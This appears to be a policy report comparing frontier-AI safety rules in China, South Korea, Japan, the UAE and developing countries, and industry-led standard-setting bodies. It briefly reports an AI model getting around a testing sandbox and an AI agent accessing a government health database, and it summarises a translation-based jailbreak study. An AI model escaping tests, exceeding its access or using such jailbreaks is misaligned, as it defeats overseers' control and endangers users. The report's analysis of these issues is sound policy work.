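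The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework, also from July 2025, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It proposes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in hacking, biology and loss of control. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer would predict a model's abilities before training, then run biology benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench to see how close the model is to that line. A model that reached a yellow line would need extra safeguards and oversight, and one that crossed a red line could face limits on further development or release.

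The two organisations published the framework as an example for others to adopt. They can't require anything of Alibaba or DeepSeek, although GCSP writes that the laboratory "requires" testing for extreme risks. No Chinese company was on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, and that gap has become more serious as Chinese models have improved. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute.

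### The November 2026 announcement

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the country would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The agency will push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative (周, 2026, *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*).

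The statement matters because disclosure and incident reporting are both candidate duties for a minimum standard. But the Chinese verb, *tuidong*, can mean anything from encouraging a company to compelling it, and Wang gave no draft or date. Caution is also warranted because the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it off. According to Caixin, the justice minister again promised in March 2026 to speed up work on AI legislation.

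Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. They would place both duties in the prevention and early-warning phases of the country's existing emergency system. Their recommendation is good evidence that neither duty currently exists. If the new law included both, China would have a statute comparable to California's.

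Wang also called for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). This proposal is probably a better starting point for negotiators than the domestic law, because governments can exchange warnings without first agreeing on what a chatbot may say.

### South Korea

Of the four countries, only South Korea has a statute aimed at high-compute models, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 covers "high-performance" systems, while Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" ones in sensitive fields such as health care. A system can fall under both categories.

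Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A draft notice set the threshold at roughly 10^26 FLOP and added risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry kept the accompanying decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The rules reach foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. Since few Korean models are likely to reach the threshold, the duty will probably fall mainly on American developers.

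Developers have to report to the ministry but not to the public. Article 32 does not require them to hire an outside auditor or give the government a model before release. The act also created an AI safety research institute to carry out evaluations.

South Korea's enforcement is very weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. That is around a fiftieth of California's. Grounds for a fine include failing to appoint a domestic representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore normally be ordered to do one before it could be fined.

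These fines are on hold until at least 22 January 2027, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least one year. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm, such as a death. The duties still apply, because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the act. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds a blunt tool and objects that the act burdens companies with reporting instead of judging how their systems perform. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues nearly the opposite, that the act is too weak, and quotes ministry documents saying the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Both could be right, since a badly designed duty can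 also go unenforced. But ITIF's alternative requires reliable safety tests for frontier models, which regulators do not yet have. The grace period may matter less for frontier developers than IAPP suggests, because a $20,000 fine is trivial for a company the size of Google. The ministry's power to order a suspension could matter much more.

The Korean company Naver published a safety framework in 2024. Naver plans to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. The framework still lacks the capability thresholds that Naver promised in Seoul. Samsung, another Korean company, was not on METR's list.

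### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act has no compute threshold and no fines. Companies have a statutory duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no penalty for breaching it. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. This approach is consistent with Japan's position in the Council of Europe talks, where it supported a carve-out for companies.

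Japan relies on the Hiroshima Code for frontier developers. The government's 2024 guidelines for business direct developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima principles. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which works with companies by agreement.

Persuasion may work better in Japan than elsewhere, since Japanese organisations filed more than a third of the first round of Hiroshima reports. However, most of those organisations do not build frontier models. AGORA lists no Japanese company among the original Seoul signatories, so Japan's industry has promised less about severe risks than Korea's.

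Japan could accept a minimum standard made up of recommendations without changing its law. If the standard required penalties, parliament would have to give the government powers that it chose not to grant in 2025.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE appears to have no statute aimed at frontier developers. Its main contribution is the safety framework that the company G42 published in February 2025. G42 tracks biological threats and offensive hacking, and sets stronger safeguards and security for higher capability thresholds. In METR's survey, the framework was as complete as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. GCSP says it also includes provisions on transparency and escalation.

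Unusually, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have already found to be below that threshold. The rule saves a developer behind the frontier from repeating expensive tests. It is risky if the other company tested badly, or if G42's model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

The UAE government is closely involved in AI through its ties to developers, rather than as a conventional regulator. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs G42. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the open-weight Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government council. The institute signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025, so it has done less than G42, which is under less direct state control.

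The Seoul text allows officials to advise companies on their risk thresholds, but an Emirati official who does so may also have an interest in the developer's success. The Emirati government could impose a new duty on its laboratories quickly, without passing a law, but other countries would have little way of knowing whether it had. The UAE also signed the Call for Control, but has not yet required testing before release.

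Agreements with foreign partners have imposed some of the obligations missing from the law. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies accepted a binding agreement on secure and responsible development, written in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Such a contract can be stricter than a law, but only the parties can enforce it.

### The candidate duties in four countries

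The word "framework" means different things in different jurisdictions. In California it means a company's own commitments, which the state can enforce. In China it usually means a committee's advice to everyone, so the existence of a Chinese framework does not show that DeepSeek has its own. Reporting also differs, since a Korean risk assessment goes to a ministry, while a Hiroshima report is published without an official check.

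In the table, "law" means a binding rule, even if the government is not yet enforcing it. "Company practice" includes voluntary pledges and published frameworks, and "none" means that no text described above contains the duty.

| Duty | China | South Korea | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework or report | Company practice, at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Company practice, at Naver | Guidance, through Hiroshima reports | Company practice, at G42 |
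| Assessment of severe risks | Guidance | Law, above the compute threshold | Guidance | Company practice |
| Government review before release | Law, mainly for content | None | None | None |
| Independent evaluation | Guidance | Company practice, under the Seoul pledge | Guidance | Company practice |
| Incident reporting | Law for cybersecurity and illegal content; guidance for other AI incidents | Law on managing incidents and submitting results | Guidance | Company practice |
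| Security of model weights | Guidance | Company practice, under the Seoul pledge | Guidance | Company practice |
| Capability thresholds or red lines | Company practice, at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Company practice, promised in Seoul but missing from Naver's framework | None | Company practice |

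## What developing countries ask of a common standard

Unlike China, South Korea, Japan and the UAE, most developing countries have no companies that build large AI models, so they would join a minimum standard mainly as users of foreign models. Many of their governments suspect that such a standard would serve the developers' home countries. They complain that rich countries would write it, that it would cover the dangers those countries fear, and that it could become an excuse to withhold the best models.

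### The charge against a frontier standard

Developing countries set out their priorities at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" for the bloc. It endorses trustworthy AI, human oversight and safeguards against bias, but it doesn't mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control.

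Earlier texts have a similar emphasis. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses on infrastructure, skills, data and investment. In a July 2025 statement, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and stressed national sovereignty and fair access to technology.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, and skills (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). At first 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* now puts the total at 91. The United States and China both endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Neither signed the Call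 for Control or the Paris Declaration. The New Delhi principles are voluntary, which probably helped attract endorsements.

The complaint about who writes the rules came up on 23 September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive norms they had little part in creating (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held others back (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)).

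The first complaint is the weakest. A country with few hospitals would suffer more from an engineered pathogen than the United States would, and a statement that more than 130 governments must accept will leave out a lot. The complaint about authorship is correct for the texts that contain real duties, since European and American institutions wrote nearly all of them.

### What they want, and who could provide it

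The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, made seven requests to the Geneva meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) covers national data, finance, training partnerships, technology transfer, open-source AI, freedom to regulate differently, and a part in setting safety and evaluation standards. The table groups these with requests from other developing countries and suggests who could meet them.

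| Request | Possible duty on developers | Duty on states |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and compute | Offer a released model on the same terms in every participating country, where export law allows | Pay for data centres and limit export controls |
| Testing capacity | Give qualified evaluators from every region access | Fund institutes and share test methods |
| Local languages | Test safeguards in listed languages and publish the results | Supply speakers and test questions |
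| Data rights | Disclose data sources and follow national data law | Pass data laws and enforce them |
| Workers and users | Protect the people who label data, and handle users' complaints | Retrain workers and support those who lose jobs |
| A share in rule-making | None | Give every region seats and votes |

Language testing would be the easiest of these to add to a developer's duties. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by trying translations into several languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In English, it complied with less than 1%. Newer models have probably closed much of that gap, but a developer that tests only in English can't know whether its own model has. Anyone can use a translation tool, so a weakness in Zulu also endangers people in Chicago. The international network of AI safety institutes included Kiswahili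 and Telugu in a joint testing exercise in 2025, so negotiators would have some shared methods to build on.

Testing capacity depends more on governments. A vague duty to support it would be easy to meet without adding much capacity. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the Geneva meeting, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, which had produced 508 tools and 498 research products but much less training. A more specific duty would require every institute that tests frontier models to host a few testers from other regions each year.

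Developers could help to pay for this, although the G77 itself asks only for "voluntary" financing. If a standard charged $5 million for each model above 10^26 FLOP, the three that Epoch AI listed in May 2026 would bring in $15 million, enough for a small testing institute but far too little for a large data centre. No safety duty on developers will do much to change which countries have the most computing power. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's report, which Brookings summarises.

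Data rights are harder to define. The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as "a sovereign resource", but a Swahili web forum might have Kenyan and Tanzanian users, an American host and a French owner. Requiring developers to obey national data law would avoid the question of ownership. Brazil's data protection authority has already enforced such a law, ordering Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and lifting the order in August after Meta agreed to changes.

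The South Centre's request on workers mostly concerns skills and a fair transition, which are governments' responsibility. But developers also rely on workers in poorer countries. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. A standard could require decent pay and psychological support for this work, although this would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

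### "Trusted partners" at Evian

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days later. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which chosen countries or companies outside the United States could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. (Trump's June executive order uses the same phrase in a different sense.)

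Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes "conditional access" to AI, similar to American policy on advanced chips. A partner would have to belong to a defined group of trusted partners and accept conditions on use and oversight that satisfied Washington. India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt took part in the G7 summit as guests, but it created no formal arrangements on AI, according to Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026). None of the four could therefore know whether it would qualify.

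Excluding a country from access to restricted models could make it less safe. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt can use a restricted model to look for flaws in its software and a bank in Nairobi can't. If the model finds a flaw in a commercial product they both use, the vendor's fix will reach both. But the model won't check the Nairobi bank's own code, and criminals with a comparable open-weight model may find flaws there before the bank does.

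The episode only partly supports Dar's warning. The American order rested on export controls, not an international standard, and applied to Germans as well as Ghanaians, so rejecting a standard would not have protected either. But a standard could make exclusion easier to defend. Once governments agree on the test score that marks a dangerous cyber capability, an official can cite that score to refuse Ghana a licence and still grant one to Germany.

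Something similar happened with nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but a group of supplier states later set its own conditions for exports. In 2008, after the United States pressed for it, the group made an exception for India, giving a country that had never joined the treaty the kind of access promised to members.

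A minimum standard could include a rule against this kind of favouritism. Any government that restricted a model on safety grounds would have to publish its reasons, set an end date and apply the same conditions to every participating country. The United States would insist on an exception for national security and might use it often, but a published reason would still give an excluded government something to challenge.

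### What they would gain from a standard

Supporters reply that staying out of the agreement doesn't protect a country from the harm. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, told the Security Council that no single country can contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia has none of the leading developers, and a government with fewer security staff might never have noticed. A standard could require the developer to notify the affected country. Few developing countries could force a developer to do this on their own.

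The duties would also fall on very few firms. A start-up in Lagos that adapts someone else's model would have no new paperwork, though it might pay more or wait longer for the model. The bigger worry is the effect on future competitors, because audits and security cost a newcomer proportionately more than a giant company. As chips get cheaper, an Indian developer might cross a fixed compute threshold within a few years, so India has its own reason to want regular reviews of the threshold.

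Some African governments have already asked for common rules. Kenya and South Africa endorsed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Africa's foreign minister told the General Assembly in the same week as the Call that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules". A government can want both testing and a say in how it is done. But Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone are only three of Africa's 54 states.

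GCSP argues that states almost always begin with narrow, practical agreements and add to them later. That is a good reason to leave compute and data rights out of a first standard, but a government that mainly wants those would need another reason to sign.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is one possible model. China and India joined within two years of a 1990 agreement on a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Negotiators could likewise pair a short list of developer duties with a separate fund for testing. But rich countries needed China and India in the ozone treaty because both could have gone on making the chemicals, whereas regulating OpenAI doesn't require Bangladesh's consent. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa may have more leverage through their critical minerals, which both linked to AI in their UN speeches.

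### India and Brazil

India has chosen not to pass a separate AI law for now. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, supported by a national database of AI incidents and an AI safety institute. The government is itself trying to meet the demand for compute, and has made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices.

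At the UN in September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. India could accept a standard made up of recommendations without much difficulty, but a binding one would go further than its domestic policy. India also has better access to the discussion than most developing countries. The Policy Center for the New South names eleven guests at the executives' lunch at Evian, and only one, Pratyush Kumar of the Indian company Sarvam AI, was from a developing country's company.

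Brazil moved towards binding rules in December 2024, when its Senate passed a broad AI bill. The bill would ban uses such as social scoring by governments, give people rights to an explanation and human review when high-risk systems make decisions about them, and require AI companies to pay for the copyrighted works they train on. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk, which the bill defines by the effect on fundamental rights, with no compute threshold. Fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation, compared with California's $1 million.

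Brazil should not yet count as a country with an AI statute. Its Chamber of Deputies was still considering the bill at the end of 2025. GCSP wrote in July 2026 that Brazil had passed a law, but it named no statute and may have been counting the Senate vote. In September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the General Assembly that failing to address the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), which is at least consistent with the bill being unfinished.

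The bill would turn several of the developing countries' requests into duties on developers without waiting for an international agreement. Brazil can try this because few companies would give up a market of more than 200 million people. If Malawi passed the same bill, a developer might stop offering its model there. Smaller countries could instead bargain as a region. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a planned Southeast Asian digital trade pact that would include common safeguards for "high-impact" models.

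### Disagreements, and a forum with little power

Developing countries take different positions. In the General Assembly, Nigeria's vice president said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", while Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate "preemptively" and offered limited liability to companies that use AI agents. A standard with generous funding might win over Bangladesh, which wants technology transfer and affordable access, but Milei would probably still object to the regulation.

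Developing countries are also joining rival groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and Pakistan is a founding member. In June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, according to Brookings.

The UN forum that includes all of these countries has little power. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but the meeting produced a summary of the discussion rather than rules. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The United States had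 already told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which gives developing countries about five months to turn their requests into draft clauses.

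## Technical standards written by industry

Employees of the leading developers are already writing definitions, test methods and reporting rules that an international minimum standard would need. A treaty might require a developer to assess biological risk without specifying how. Someone would still have to decide which tests count as an assessment and what score is worrying, and those decisions would largely determine what the developer has to do. Companies will probably write the first draft of these details whatever governments do, but governments can still influence who else takes part and what happens to a company that ignores the resulting standards.

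### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, in July 2023. The launch came five days after the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each member firm. xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers are not members.

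The Frontier Model Forum mostly turns its members' practices into documents that others can use. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. The reports cover capability tests, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risk, which are the main parts of a safety framework. One brief describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or stronger safeguards. Another proposes which biological test results companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private, a decision that a regulator might have expected to make. On 7 July 2026, the closing day of the Geneva dialogue, the Forum published a brief on multilingual testing, so companies already have a text on one of the duties that would most help developing countries.

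In March 2025 the six firms agreed to share information about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to steal a model) and dangerous capabilities. For example, if Google found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, it could warn Anthropic privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws, and that the Forum plans to try the system with frontier companies outside its membership. The update gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether firms share their most embarrassing problems or only routine ones. The agreement is voluntary, unlike a legal duty to report incidents to a government.

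The Forum's ideas can reach officials quickly. On 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in a brief that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that each needs a precise scope. Two days later it presented the same distinctions at a workshop run by NIST, the US government's standards agency (slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, NIST, 2026). The distinctions are sensible, but companies also benefit from a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so officials should hear from people who prefer a wide one.

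### From company practice to a formal standard

The Forum's reports have no official status, but a formal standard that drew on them would. In June 2026, INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, opened a project on managing the unique risks of frontier AI. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, the private body that accredits INCITS and other American standards developers, invited industry, government, academics and civil society to take part. The standard, INCITS 594, will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats.

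The Forum is close to this project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in ANSI's announcement, which also named him as moderator of a July session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. These ties don't make the Forum the standard's author. ANSI's rules require a balance of interests, public comment and a right of appeal, and the Forum's own reports went through no comparable process. Even so, a large developer can pay several engineers to attend every meeting, which a small charity usually can't afford to do.

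A company's practice could become a legal duty in five steps:

1. A developer writes a biological threshold into its own safety framework.
2. The Forum compares its members' thresholds and publishes what they have in common.
3. INCITS turns the common version into an American standard.
4. ANSI, which represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), proposes it as an international one.
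5. Legislators refer to the standard in a law.

The first two steps have already happened, and the third has begun. The fifth is partly in place, even though there is no standard to cite yet. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use national and international standards. Once INCITS finishes, these developers will have to address its text, though they could explain why they don't follow it.

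### What the existing standards lack

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, already publish standards for AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, what records staff keep, and how managers review the system. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification shows that the company has an orderly process, but a certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

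ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. Both are closer to what a safety framework does. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compared these and related standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that the standards and the frameworks each contained much of what the other lacked.

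| | Company safety frameworks | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A short list of severe ones | The organisation identifies its own |
| Trigger for safeguards | Capability thresholds, often without a stated rationale | Risk criteria that the organisation should justify |
| Link between test results and the likelihood and severity of harm | Often left implicit | Expected |
| Responsibility | An officer, executives or a committee, depending on the company | Top management, with a separate oversight body |
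| Resources for managing risk | Usually unclear or missing | The organisation should provide enough |
| Incident reporting | In some frameworks | Not explicitly covered |
| Outside testing | In some frameworks | Rarely covered |
| Revision | When the company chooses | ISO reviews its standards every five years |

If a model answers 60% of the questions on a difficult virology test correctly, that score might cross a threshold in a company's framework that requires filters on biological questions. Someone applying the ISO standards would ask how much likelier an attack has become, how many people it might kill, and how much risk remains once the filters are on. These are better questions, but researchers can't yet answer them with much confidence, and nothing in the general standards would have led the company to run a virology test. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.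 Companies would then have to justify their thresholds, say in advance what each test result could lead to, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

In Europe, formal standards could eventually replace the EU Code of Practice. Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested and accepted. A company that followed such a standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have so far worked mainly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, in fields such as hiring and medicine. If they take up frontier models, a standard written by committees in which companies usually have a strong presence could replace the Code, which independent experts wrote. As a safeguard, the Act lets the Commission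 write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate ones.

### The proposals at Evian

Formal committees are slow, and in June 2026 the heads of the leading companies proposed an alternative. At a lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, Sam Altman called for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The forum would also analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) quotes him warning the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

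OpenAI's Chris Lehane said governments and companies had been "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, Semafor reported. He hoped common standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. The Fable 5 directive had been issued five days earlier, which gave allies an obvious reason to be interested. Lehane's account comes from a company that wanted the forum, and the summit did not create one.

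An OpenAI official also said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. G20 leaders set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis. Its members are public authorities, such as finance ministries and central banks. It cannot force them to act, but they commit to applying its standards at home and review one another's progress. Banks comment on the standards but do not vote on them, and OpenAI would be in the same position if governments took Carney's comparison literally.

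In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published a month later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed an American body based on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, not by compute. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from.

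Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release. The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the body he proposed running by the end of the year.

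### The planned Standards Authority

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The other reported details of the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays the tentative name and a planned launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no launch has been reported since.

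The fullest retelling, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. It may also accredit auditors too late for the White House accord's December deadline.

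The companies had wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order reportedly stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new regulation, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. The Authority would therefore start without the features that give FINRA its power.

| | FINRA | Financial Stability Board | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
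|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Public and industry governors | Public authorities | A board including independent experts | Not settled |
| Government oversight | Securities and Exchange Commission | Governments are the members | Federal | None |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, for most brokers | They follow national rules | Not at first, later yes | Apparently not |
| Penalty | Fines or expulsion from the business | Pressure from other members | No access to the US market | Not set out |

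### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard can start without penalties and gain them later. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that the most direct way is for a law to cite the standard. The law may make the standard compulsory or, as with Europe's harmonised standards, give companies that follow it an easier way to prove compliance.

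Courts can give a standard force without any new law. If a model helped someone cause a disaster and the victims sued the developer for negligence, their lawyers would ask whether it had taken reasonable care. A developer that had skipped tests all its competitors ran would struggle to show that it had. Running those tests would be a good defence but not a complete one, because a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about, and the court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Frontier developers could likewise be found negligent even if they all followed the same weak standard.

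Buyers and insurers can also impose a standard by contract. Card companies require shops that take card payments to follow a private data security standard, and American fire insurers helped fund the testing of electrical equipment from the 1890s. A government or a large bank could likewise refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet the INCITS standard. This would put little pressure on the developer of a free open-weight model, because users can download it without signing a purchase contract. Insurers would also have limited influence, since no insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic.

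### Speed, expertise and capture

The best argument for letting industry write the standards is that nobody else can do it fast enough. ISO's five-year cycle would span several generations of models, while Hassabis suggests updating tests every quarter at first. Companies also know things outsiders don't, such as which safeguards users keep breaking. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also argued for industry-led standards in Europe, with government oversight.

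There is also a case for keeping politicians at a distance. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. That preference is easy to understand after the Fable 5 directive, which singled out one company. But a body that three competitors design and pay for is independent only of the White House, not of OpenAI.

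Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has an interest in the matter, since a standard based on the leaders' practice would probably require capability thresholds, and METR found none in Cohere's framework. But his concern about who writes the rules is fair, because the founders could choose tests that small rivals can't afford, or leave out any test that their own next model might fail.

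Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown among developers, but competitors who agree to hold back their products would normally risk an antitrust case. Supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission helps protect FINRA's rules from such challenges. An Authority with no government supervisor would have less protection when coordination might matter most.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which got their income from the companies they rated. It recommends that no industry money fund decisions about what "safe" means, and that companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. This is a good division, but money is only one source of influence. The reported candidates for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul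 Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI foundation's board. Both are highly qualified, and the field is so small that most qualified people have ties to a developer.

The Authority's first round is not expected to include some important developers, among them Meta and many open-weight developers, and no report mentions a Chinese member. Hassabis would apply the tests to Chinese models sold in the United States, but that would make Moonshot subject to rules it had no part in writing. ISO and the IEC work more slowly than the Authority, but they have the right members for an international minimum standard, including China, which has one vote like every other member country. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests using different groups for different subjects: allied countries for safety thresholds, and the United States and China together for matters such as incident response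 plans.

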